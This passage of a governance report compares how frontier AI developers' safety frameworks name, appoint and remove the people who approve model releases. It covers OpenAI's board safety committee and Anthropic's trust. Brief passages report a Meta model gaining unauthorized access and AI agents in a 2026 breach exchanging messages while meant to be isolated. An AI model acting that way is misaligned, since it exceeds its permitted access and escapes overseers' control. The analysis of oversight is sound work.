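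Replacing Kaplan as RSO would leave less evidence of a breach. Version 3.4 doesn't prohibit replacing the RSO while a decision is pending, and Amodei could probably do so unless the board had reserved the appointment for itself. The new RSO could approve the release the same day. The outside reviewers would then find both approvals in place, and they assess whether the procedure was followed, not whether the decision was wise.

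The directors and trustees would receive the approved Risk Report and the internal feedback on it, including the objection if Kaplan had submitted it in writing as part of that feedback. They might not learn of it if Kaplan had raised it only in conversation with Amodei, although a co-founder would have little trouble reaching them directly. A less prominent RSO would have more to lose by bypassing the chief executive.

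The LTBT could also ask for an outside review, but the review would rarely arrive in time to settle a dispute over a release planned for the same month. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, and METR published its review of the August report in November. A faster safeguard would be to require the board's consent for any change of RSO while an approval is pending, and to have the outgoing RSO explain the disagreement to the directors before they vote.

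## What other developers' frameworks say about who names safety decision-makers

OpenAI's safety framework makes clear that the chief executive chooses the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Of seven leading developers' frameworks, it seems to be the only one that identifies who appoints the people judging the developer's models. None of the seven appears to identify who can remove them.

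METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with published policies in December 2025. Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, the other ten were Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere. Several companies have rewritten their frameworks since then, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

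The five best-known of these other developers describe their decision-makers differently. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to an "appropriate governance function" without identifying it. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* names two posts, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) leaves the decision to "Executive Officers", and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* leaves it to "senior leadership". xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) assigns risks to individual "risk owners".

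| Developer | Role or body | Appointing authority | Term | Who may remove members | Final release decision | Board involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | One year | Not stated | Chief executive or designee | Board committee oversees; board may reverse |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Chief executive and RSO | Receives Risk Reports; must approve some |
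| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate governance function" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The same function | Not stated for releases |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer; Director of Alignment and Risk | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Chief AI Officer; one passage also allows the Director | General compliance oversight |
| Microsoft | Executive Officers for AI governance | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Executive Officers or their delegates | General oversight |
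| Amazon | Senior leadership | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Senior leadership | Not stated |
| xAI | Risk owners | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The entries for xAI reflect its rules on risk management and incident reporting.

OpenAI's only entry in the appointment column doesn't show independence, because the person listed there also makes the release decision. Someone may hold the power even where the entry is "not stated". At Google, for example, somebody decides who reviews a model, and the company may well have written internal rules about it.

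The frameworks may leave out who names safety decision-makers because of how they originated, and their drafters probably give much more thought to bioweapons than to committee membership. Microsoft and Amazon both trace their frameworks to commitments that AI companies made around the Seoul summit of May 2024, and both texts mostly concern dangerous capabilities, tests and safeguards. The governance section of Google DeepMind's 20-page document is three sentences long.

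### Executives who answer for the product

An earlier version of Meta's framework mentioned only "senior decision-makers" in a centralized review. The current version, announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), puts the Chief AI Officer in charge of the whole process of evaluating models and reducing their risks.

Alexandr Wang was Meta's Chief AI Officer when the company published its framework in April 2026, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). He also ran Meta Superintelligence Labs, the team that had built Muse Spark. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described the model as the first since Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, began a multibillion-dollar overhaul of the company's AI work to keep pace with rivals. Wang therefore had to judge whether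 a model was safe enough, even though Zuckerberg would presumably blame him if it came out late.

Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk, a manager who is not on the board, does most of the safety work. The Director carries out the risk assessments, prepares the public reports on them and updates the framework. The Chief AI Officer supervises the Director and must ensure that the Director has enough staff, money and computing power. This duty is welcome, but the Director still depends on one executive for resources and probably for the job itself.

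The Director's authority isn't entirely clear. In one passage, Meta has "the Chief AI Officer or the Director" approve a model for deployment, but in another, deployment requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Perhaps the Director handles routine cases and the Chief AI Officer handles important ones. On either reading, the Director cannot veto a release that the Chief AI Officer supports.

The Director may have more leverage before Meta applies safeguards. At that stage, both the Chief AI Officer and the Director assign the model a risk threshold, which determines the security measures it needs. A Director who thought a model belonged in the "high" category could refuse to agree to "moderate", though that would mean refusing their own supervisor. Meta's framework has no procedure for resolving such a disagreement.

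At Amazon, if a model exceeds a critical threshold in an evaluation, the testing team must report the result to the senior vice president for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards and makes a "go/no-go decision".

The senior vice president has much the same conflict of interest as Meta's Chief AI Officer. Including the security chief and the lawyers is sensible because they probably have less at stake in the launch. Amazon doesn't specify whether these recipients are the "senior leadership" that decides, or whether one of them could stop a release by objecting. The duty to report also applies only if the model is found to have exceeded the threshold. If the testers disagree about an ambiguous result, they may settle it among themselves or with their own manager, whom the framework doesn't identify.

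Microsoft gives the decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance program, or to their delegates. This sounds more independent than Meta's arrangement because Microsoft defines the officers by their responsibility for governance. But the framework doesn't give their titles, so readers can't check whether they also run AI products.

These officers receive the test results with a recommendation that must set out the case that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the benefits outweigh it, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. They must also assess whether the people behind the recommendation tried in good faith to find out what the model could do. This is a useful check on a team that might be tempted to test too lightly, but it works less well if an executive officer has told the team that the launch date is fixed.

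Microsoft requires the internal experts who decide whether to bring in outside evaluators to be independent of the model development team. It sets no such requirement for the people who write the recommendation or for the officers who accept it. The company's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the framework before Microsoft adopts them but has no stated part in release decisions. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* mentions a central oversight process that products go through before release.

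There are good reasons to let senior executives decide. They can postpone a launch, move engineers onto a safeguard that isn't working, and explain the delay to customers, while a safety officer can often only ask for these things. An executive who personally approves a release also can't easily blame a committee afterward. But that executive usually has the most to lose from a delay, and these three companies' frameworks don't require a second approval from anyone with less at stake. Anthropic's framework does, although its chief executive may be able to choose who gives that approval.

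### Google's unnamed reviewers

Google DeepMind's rule is stricter on paper than Meta's. Once a model reaches a capability level in its framework, Google may release it outside the company only after the "appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. The same rule applies to high-risk uses inside the company, such as automating AI research. For the most dangerous levels, the reviewers must also have a safety case, a reasoned argument that safeguards have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level.

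These reviewers have a lot of discretion. They can let Google skip the main capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. They can also rely on a marginal risk argument. At Anthropic, doing so can require approval from the board and the company's trust, while Google DeepMind leaves the decision to the same unnamed function.

Other Google documents suggest who this might be. Google's (2026) update on AI responsibility describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that "approves model releases", which makes it the most likely candidate. The update also mentions an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. A few months earlier, Google DeepMind (2025) had described a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews ethics and safety assessments. The framework doesn't name any of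 these bodies or their members.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's team, considers the latest version of the framework an improvement overall but calls its governance section "thin". The author complains that the section doesn't explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The commentary also notes that Google, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, doesn't appear to have a separate framework for its legal obligations, which the author tentatively welcomes. However, this leaves no obvious second document that might contain the missing rules.

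### Risk owners at xAI

A risk owner at xAI has to reduce a particular risk and watch for serious incidents connected with it. The job differs from a safety officer's because xAI doesn't require the risk owner's consent to release a model. The owner of cyberattack risk could believe that a model's safeguards were poor and have no formal way to stop its release.

Giving each risk to one person has an advantage over giving it to a committee, whose members can all assume that somebody else is dealing with a problem. But that person needs enough authority to deal with it. In the passages on risk owners, xAI explains what they are responsible for, but not whom they report to or what they can order other staff to do.

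xAI promises to go ahead with a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable", but doesn't say who determines this. The omission mattered less under the previous version of its framework, which set two numerical conditions for deployment (xAI, 2025). A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Readers could compare published results with these limits without knowing who had approved the release.

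xAI's June 2026 version gives no such figures in its rules on accepting risk. The decision instead reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". This may well be an improvement, since a fixed limit could let through a model that lies 49% of the time, and tests can miss a great deal. But the move from fixed limits to judgment makes it more important to know who makes the decision.

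### The release dispute at Meta and Google DeepMind

The clearest contrast is between Meta, which names the person who decides, and Google DeepMind, which has a firm rule but doesn't name anyone.

Suppose Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk thinks a new model would give too much help to hackers, while Zuckerberg wants to release it this month. The Chief AI Officer can consult the relevant teams, overrule the Director and approve the release without anyone being replaced. If the Chief AI Officer wants a favorable assessment on file, no rule in the framework prevents the Director from being replaced, and the new Director could then sign off on the safeguards.

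The Director could report a violation of the framework. Meta is still developing its procedure for such reports, but it plans to send all of them to its internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director. If the Director reported the Chief AI Officer, the internal governance function would therefore be the only recipient not involved in the dispute, and the framework doesn't require it to tell the board.

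If the Chief AI Officer objected instead, Zuckerberg might rely on the passage that allows the Director to approve a model, or appoint a new Chief AI Officer. Replacing an executive as prominent as Wang would be international news, so the Chief AI Officer has much better practical protection than the Director. But the Chief AI Officer heads the lab that built the model, and so is also less likely to object.

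Suppose Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum is the "appropriate governance function" and finds the same risk unacceptable. Under the framework, the release can't go ahead. The framework has no provision for the chief executive to override the finding, so the forum is in a far stronger position than Meta's Director or OpenAI's SAG.

Management has at least two ways around this. It could change the forum's membership and ask again, since the framework doesn't give members fixed terms or limit their removal. Or it could take the matter to a more senior body and treat that body as the "appropriate" one. Google mentions "escalation procedures" but doesn't describe them. Some of Alphabet's directors would hear about a dispute that reached the AGI Futures Council, which would be a real safeguard, but they might never learn of one that management settled by replacing two members of the forum.

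I expect the objector would lose most versions of the dispute at Meta and have a fair chance at Google DeepMind, provided that management respects the forum's membership. But the public could more easily assign responsibility at Meta, because if the model later caused serious harm, journalists and legislators would know which executive's approval to ask about.

Even Meta's framework leaves important approvals unclear. In August 2026, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta about an incident in which one of its models had gained unauthorized access. The office's questions included who at the company could approve running a model with fewer refusals of cyber-related requests. The framework counts internal use as deployment, so the answer might be the Chief AI Officer. But a test run isn't obviously a deployment, and the senator's office evidently couldn't tell from what Meta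 had published.

### Is there a good reason to leave the rules out?

The best argument for leaving appointment rules out of a framework is flexibility. AI companies reorganize often, and a framework that lists posts and committees can be out of date within months. If Meta split its AI division in two, it would have to amend such a framework before anyone could be sure who approved what. A large company also reviews many kinds of launches, and the experts suited to reviewing a biology model may not be suited to reviewing a coding agent.

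Company law also partly fills the gap, since management can normally choose its internal reviewers unless the board has decided otherwise. On this view, readers could guess as much without a safety framework spelling it out. Publishing the reviewers' names might even expose them to lobbying or harassment.

These arguments justify leaving out names, and perhaps job titles, but they are much weaker reasons for leaving out who appoints the reviewers. A sentence such as "the chief executive chooses the members of the forum" would remain true after almost any reorganization, and OpenAI's framework shows that such a statement can be short.

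Company law also can't show whether an objector was replaced properly. It identifies who had the power to replace them, but without a fixed term, a list of permitted reasons or a required procedure, there is no standard for judging the replacement. If outsiders heard that a reviewer had left Google's forum, they couldn't tell whether it was a punishment, and the same is true of OpenAI's SAG.

Microsoft lets staff report concerns about its framework anonymously and protects them from retaliation, and Meta promises similar protection. But as with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), such promises do little to protect a reviewer whom the company can replace without breaking any rule.

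Companies could fix much of this by publishing who appoints the reviewers and requiring notice to the board whenever a reviewer leaves while a release is under consideration. Management could still choose whichever reviewers it wanted, and their names could stay private. The main drawback for companies would be some embarrassment, because several would probably have to admit that the executives who want to release a model also choose the people who review it.

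## OpenAI's board safety committee and who controls its membership

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop a release that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has approved. Its members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, so Altman can't dismiss them on his own. But no published document gives the SSC a say in who sits on the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or who runs the safety teams, and the committee depends on those people for most of its information.

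### From advisers to overseers

When OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, Altman was one of its leaders. The other directors on it were Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman (OpenAI, 2024). Five company executives joined them: the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI forms safety and security committee to oversee AI projects* (2024) put the total at nine. Six of the nine therefore worked for the company whose safety they were reviewing, and Altman was the boss of the other five. The SSC could only make recommendations to the full board.

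In September 2024, after the SSC had spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safeguards, the board turned it into an independent oversight committee. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), its four members were Zico Kolter, the new chair, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; D'Angelo; Seligman; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, reported that Altman was no longer a member. The five executives had also left the committee.

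This made the SSC more independent but probably less well informed. The heads of preparedness and safety systems were no longer members, and "company leadership" would now brief the SSC on major releases. OpenAI also promised it "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams, which is a useful second source of information if management doesn't choose the representatives.

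The SSC also gained the authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI said the committee would exercise this oversight "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether the committee's four directors could stop a release by themselves.

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

OpenAI had to satisfy two state attorneys general before it could restructure in October 2025, because they supervise charities. Its original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Under the final plan, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the operating company, now a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group.

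The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarizes them. Under both, the SSC stays at the Foundation and can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The SSC can therefore stop a model that the SAG and Altman both consider safe under the Preparedness Framework. Neither document requires a full board vote for the SSC to use this power.

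The Foundation and OpenAI Group are separate corporations, so a Foundation committee has no automatic authority over OpenAI Group's staff. California therefore required a contract between them that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. OpenAI must give the attorney general the contract and any material amendments, as well as notice before materially changing the SSC's authority.

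The conditions also require OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director who opposed delaying a model's release because it would reduce sales would break this rule, but one who said that people would benefit from having the model sooner might not.

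KPBS (2025) quoted Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, as saying that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the Safety and Security Committee. Robert Weissman, a critic of the restructuring, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

Kolter testified in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the SSC had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal advocates who have criticized the restructuring, quotes this testimony and adds that Kolter recalled no pushback.

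That is encouraging, but the public doesn't know which models the SSC delayed, for how long or why. Kolter spoke of requests, as he had earlier in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), where he said the SSC could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". OpenAI's agreement to these requests doesn't show that it would obey an order. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the SSC, or that the SSC has so far asked only for delays that management could easily accept.

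The exact scope of the SSC's power is also unclear. Its authority rests partly on a resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted in September 2024. OpenAI has not published that resolution or, as of September 2026, the contract with OpenAI Group, so outsiders can't tell what counts as a safety and security action.

### The chair and the second outside director

The SSC's chair must be a Foundation director and may not be a director of OpenAI Group. Kolter can attend all of the Group's board and committee meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors, but he cannot vote. He can therefore follow the company's plans without being responsible for its profits. He also has a university post, so he doesn't depend on OpenAI for his career.

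The memorandum doesn't apply this limit to the other members, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sat on both boards after the restructuring. They vote on halting a release in their role as Foundation directors, but they may also discuss the company's revenue as Group directors. California requires directors with both roles to take annual training on their separate duties, but training can't remove the conflict between those duties.

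In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and is a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Like Kolter, he is a non-voting observer on the Group's board. The Foundation said that in his government role he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

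In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also said that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices. A board that wanted a quiet committee would be very unlikely to pick him, so his appointment is fairly good evidence that most directors wanted the SSC to be stronger, or at least to look stronger.

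Christiano's appointment also helped OpenAI meet a deadline. Delaware required the Foundation to have at least two directors outside the Group's board within a year of the restructuring, and he became the second. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. Christiano serves the purpose of that rule just as well as an earlier director would, though "current" could be read strictly to mean someone already on the board in October 2025, which would rule him out.

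Christiano's arrival makes it a little harder to install a more compliant chair. The agreements name Kolter as the initial chair but don't give him a fixed term, so the Foundation's board could presumably replace him. Unless another director has left the Group's board, Christiano is the only other eligible person. To choose anyone else, the Foundation's board would have to recruit a new director or have an existing one leave the Group's board.

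### Who appoints the directors

The published conditions don't specify who appoints or removes the SSC's members. The Foundation's board presumably does both, subject to the rule about the chair, since the SSC is one of its committees. California's notice requirement covers changes to the SSC's authority, not its membership. Delaware more broadly requires notice before "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover the removal of a chair but is less likely to cover an ordinary change of members.

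The Foundation's directors seem to choose each other. OpenAI set up the nonprofit in 2015 as a non-stock corporation, so it has no shareholders to vote directors out. *Non-profit motives*, a press article from November 2023, reported that the bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove board members and that the board was "answerable only to itself". OpenAI may have changed the bylaws since then, but the 2025 conditions don't give anyone else the right to choose Foundation directors. The attorneys general can go to court if the directors neglect their duties.

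| Position | Who appoints | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation director | Foundation board, by majority (2023 bylaws) | Foundation board, by majority (2023 bylaws) |
| SSC member | Not stated; presumably the Foundation board | Not stated; presumably the Foundation board |
| OpenAI Group director | Foundation board | Foundation board at any time; shareholders by a two-thirds vote, within limits |
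| Chief executive of OpenAI Group | Group board, under Delaware's default rules | Group board, under the same rules |
| SAG member | Chief executive or designee | Not stated; in practice, management |
| Head of safety | Not stated; in practice, management | Not stated; in practice, management |

The OpenAI Foundation holds a special class of stock that gives it the sole right to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group, the operating company, and it "can replace directors at any time", according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

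Shareholders have a narrower removal power. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that a two-thirds vote can remove a Group director, but that the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. On those figures, if the Foundation opposed a removal, holders of about nine-tenths of the other shares, including Microsoft, would have to support it. If the removal succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

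Shareholders can't vote anyone off the SSC, because it is a committee of the Foundation. An SSC member who angered investors might lose a seat on the Group's board but still be able to halt a release.

The Foundation's power to replace Group directors is weakened because most of them are also Foundation directors. OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors after the restructuring, and all except Kolter also joined the Group's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026, and Christiano later joined only the Foundation's. If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board. OpenAI says this overlap avoids "fragmented governance". It makes deadlock between the boards unlikely, but it also means the Foundation would rarely check a decision that the Group's board had already made.

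Altman is one of the eleven directors and has a single vote, so he would need at least five others to vote with him to change the SSC's membership, assuming everyone votes. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to him, but Christiano's appointment suggests that they don't always want what would be easiest for management.

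The Foundation also has a financial reason to favor speed. Besides its shares, it holds a warrant that will give it significant additional equity if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC's decisions about releases. Directors have less temptation than an executive with shares, because the money would go to charitable work rather than to them, but a director could sincerely believe that a richer Foundation would do more good.

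### The dismissal of November 2023

OpenAI's directors have dismissed their chief executive once, in November 2023. The nonprofit's board had six members at the time: Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders used their majority to dismiss Altman and remove him from the board. They said publicly that he had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no examples.

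Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Reuters reported that investors were considering suing the board. Within five days, the directors agreed to bring Altman back. Of the six, only D'Angelo kept his seat throughout, and Taylor joined him on a new board. By the following May, Altman was a director again and helping to lead the SSC.

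The board kept its legal authority throughout. The directors didn't need anyone's permission to dismiss Altman, no court reversed the decision, and investors could not vote to replace the board. Altman's return also required the directors' consent. Those who left resigned under enormous pressure as part of a settlement, but nobody else had the power to remove them. In the Musk trial, expert witness Schizer testified that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission, Piedmont Exedra reported.

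The directors didn't have enough support to make the dismissal last. They could appoint a new chief executive but couldn't make anyone work for that person. The nonprofit's mission made the threat by most of the staff to move to Microsoft harder to resist, because they would have gone on building the same kind of AI there with no nonprofit above them. A director who still believed that Altman should go could reasonably have concluded that bringing him back was safer.

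The episode does not show that removal power at OpenAI is worthless. The directors used it suddenly, with little public explanation, and apparently without first winning over the staff or Microsoft. A board with a documented safety finding and a successor whom employees trusted might have done much better. The episode also does not show how staff would react if the SSC delayed a model by three weeks. Few would resign over that, and some safety staff would probably welcome the delay.

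November 2023 is more relevant to the last step of a dispute, dismissing the chief executive. If Altman ignored an order from the SSC, the Foundation could sue under the contract or replace the Group's directors, and the new directors could dismiss him. They would face the same problem as the 2023 board, but with some advantages it lacked: a written agreement, two attorneys general watching, and a rule that makes profits irrelevant to the decision. However, the company is now far larger, and employees own ordinary shares in it, so a change of chief executive might cost them a great deal of money.

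### Staff the SSC cannot protect

The SSC appears to have no say in hiring or dismissing the SAG's members or the head of safety. Neither California's memorandum nor Delaware's list of conditions mentions these decisions, and the Preparedness Framework lets the chief executive decide who sits on the SAG. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that OpenAI filled the vacant post of head of preparedness in February 2026 by hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. Nothing published indicates that the SSC had a part in that choice.

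If the SSC has an approval right over the company's actions "relating to safety and security", it could argue that the right covers dismissing the head of safety during a review. But the memorandum ties the right to processes and practices for developing and deploying models, and most lawyers would probably treat a dismissal as an employment matter. The unpublished contract may settle the question.

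Without that protection, the SSC could keep its power to halt releases but gradually lose the ability to tell when to use it. Suppose the head of safety warns the SSC about a model, the SSC delays it, and management replaces the head of safety a month later. The delay still stands, but the successor knows what happened and describes the next model's risks a little more mildly. The SSC then sees no reason to object and approves a release it would have stopped if the previous head of safety had described the risks.

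A committee with its own investigators could check such a report, but the SSC's members are part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the operating company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If other directors agree, they may not think the SSC needs investigators.

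The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows how much can happen before a committee has anything to decide. Not For Private Gain recounts from OpenAI's disclosures that staff noticed in May that AI agents were exchanging messages when they should have been isolated from each other. On June 27, responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about these warnings. The SSC's power to halt a release would have been of little use because the model was still in testing. Its power to require safeguards might have helped, but only if its members had known about the problem.

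OpenAI later said that the SSC would oversee the investigation of the breach. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in that investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed the SSC and the SAG directly in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they had acted within the company's norms and that their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak. But OpenAI said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

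Without the evidence behind that finding, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Safety staff can break confidentiality rules like anyone else, and a company must be able to dismiss those who do. But the SSC has an interest in finding out what happened even if OpenAI was entirely right, because other employees will decide what to tell it partly based on what they think happened. The three researchers' letter doesn't mention any role for the SSC in the decision, and they evidently felt they had to introduce themselves to its members.

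### The release dispute before the SSC

Suppose the SAG again recommends limiting a model with "High" cyberattack capabilities to vetted security firms, and Altman decides to release it to everyone. If the SSC learns of the objection in time and agrees with it, it can order the company to hold the model back. Altman has no published power to overrule the SSC. He could ask the Foundation's board to intervene, but a majority would have to side with him in writing against the board's own safety committee. Two attorneys general would likely ask the board to explain its decision.

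That position is far stronger than the SAG's. Trying to remove Kolter or Christiano during such a dispute would also be so noticeable that most directors would probably rather argue about the model.

Management's easier course is to keep strong objections from reaching the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Altman can drop a member of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) when their one-year term ends, and the company can move the head of safety to another job. Neither step requires management to ask the SSC or, as far as the published rules show, to tell it. On their face, the commitments to the attorneys general don't prohibit either step.

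The Foundation could fix part of this without a new law or agreement. California's memorandum requires the company to provide the resources and personnel that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The directors could demand full-time technical staff for the SSC. The Foundation would do better still to employ them itself, so that the company's management couldn't dismiss them for reporting bad news.

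Protecting the company's own safety staff would take another rule, such as requiring the SSC's consent before management removes the head of safety or the SAG's chair. Altman could fairly object that he can't run a company if directors choose his managers. A milder rule would let him remove either officer but require him to notify the SSC first and let the departing officer meet privately with its members. The SSC would then at least hear that officer's objection before deciding whether to release the model.

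## Anthropic's trust, founders and board: who can remove whom

Anthropic's outside check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), elects and removes a majority of the company's directors and leaves release decisions to them and the executives, whereas OpenAI's, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), can stop a particular release. The trustees can affect Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) only indirectly. They choose directors, the directors can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and he can probably reassign the RSO.

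The founders' position in this chain changed when Anthropic went public in November 2026. The special voting share for the founders, which the October prospectus had proposed, now exists. The offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each closed on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Position | Who appoints | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|
| RSO | Not stated; probably the chief executive | Not stated; probably the chief executive, unless the board has reserved the decision |
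| Chief executive | Board, under Delaware's default rules | Board, under the same rules |
| Four directors | LTBT, with a further approval needed for one seat | LTBT |
| Three directors | General shareholder vote, in which the founders hold 50.1% | The same vote, under Delaware's default rules |
| Trustee | Existing trustees, by majority | Not stated; a term lapses after a year unless renewed |

### How the trustees are chosen

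The trust has five seats. According to the summary of the final prospectus in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a majority of the existing trustees appoints each new trustee, after giving advance notice to the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms.

Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also serve one-year terms, but OpenAI's chief executive decides who stays. At Anthropic the other trustees presumably decide, so Amodei can't get rid of an awkward trustee by waiting for the term to end, though the other trustees could.

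Management gets some notice of new appointments. Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, the chair of its board and the chief executive's sister, sits on the committee that receives it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Nasdaq normally requires an independent nominating committee but exempts "controlled companies", and that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic one. The notice gives her a chance to argue against a candidate before the trustees vote, but not a veto.

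*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that four people held seats when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. Bernanke and Stubbs have joined since June.

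Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, gave up the fifth seat in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with the company while a trustee. But Anthropic presents the trust as insulated from any financial interest in the company, and a trustee who hopes for an executive job there has one. Making trustees wait a year or two before they could join the company would remove most of the temptation.

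### What the trust can and can't do

The trust's main power comes from a single share of Class T stock, which carries no claim on profits but lets the trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the number of directors the trustees could elect grew in stages. They have had the right to elect four since February 2026.

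The trustees elect directors, but the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). So they can't appoint an RSO, veto the RSO's dismissal or hold back a model. They also can't give orders to the directors they elect, because directors must use their own judgment on behalf of the company. If the trustees dislike that judgment, they can choose a different director.

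When Cuéllar joined the trust, Anthropic described the trust's role as selecting directors and advising the board and leadership on the benefits and risks of AI. Executives can ignore this advice, but they may be less comfortable doing so when the adviser elects most of the board.

The prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit mandate for management to defer to the board. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy partly fills the gap by requiring approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. But the policy is voluntary, and the directors would have to decide for themselves to step in.

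The same policy gave the trust new powers in April 2026. The trustees now receive regular briefings on matters related to Anthropic's Risk Reports, and they can request an outside review of a report. They must also approve the reviewer, so management alone can't pick one it expects to be friendly.

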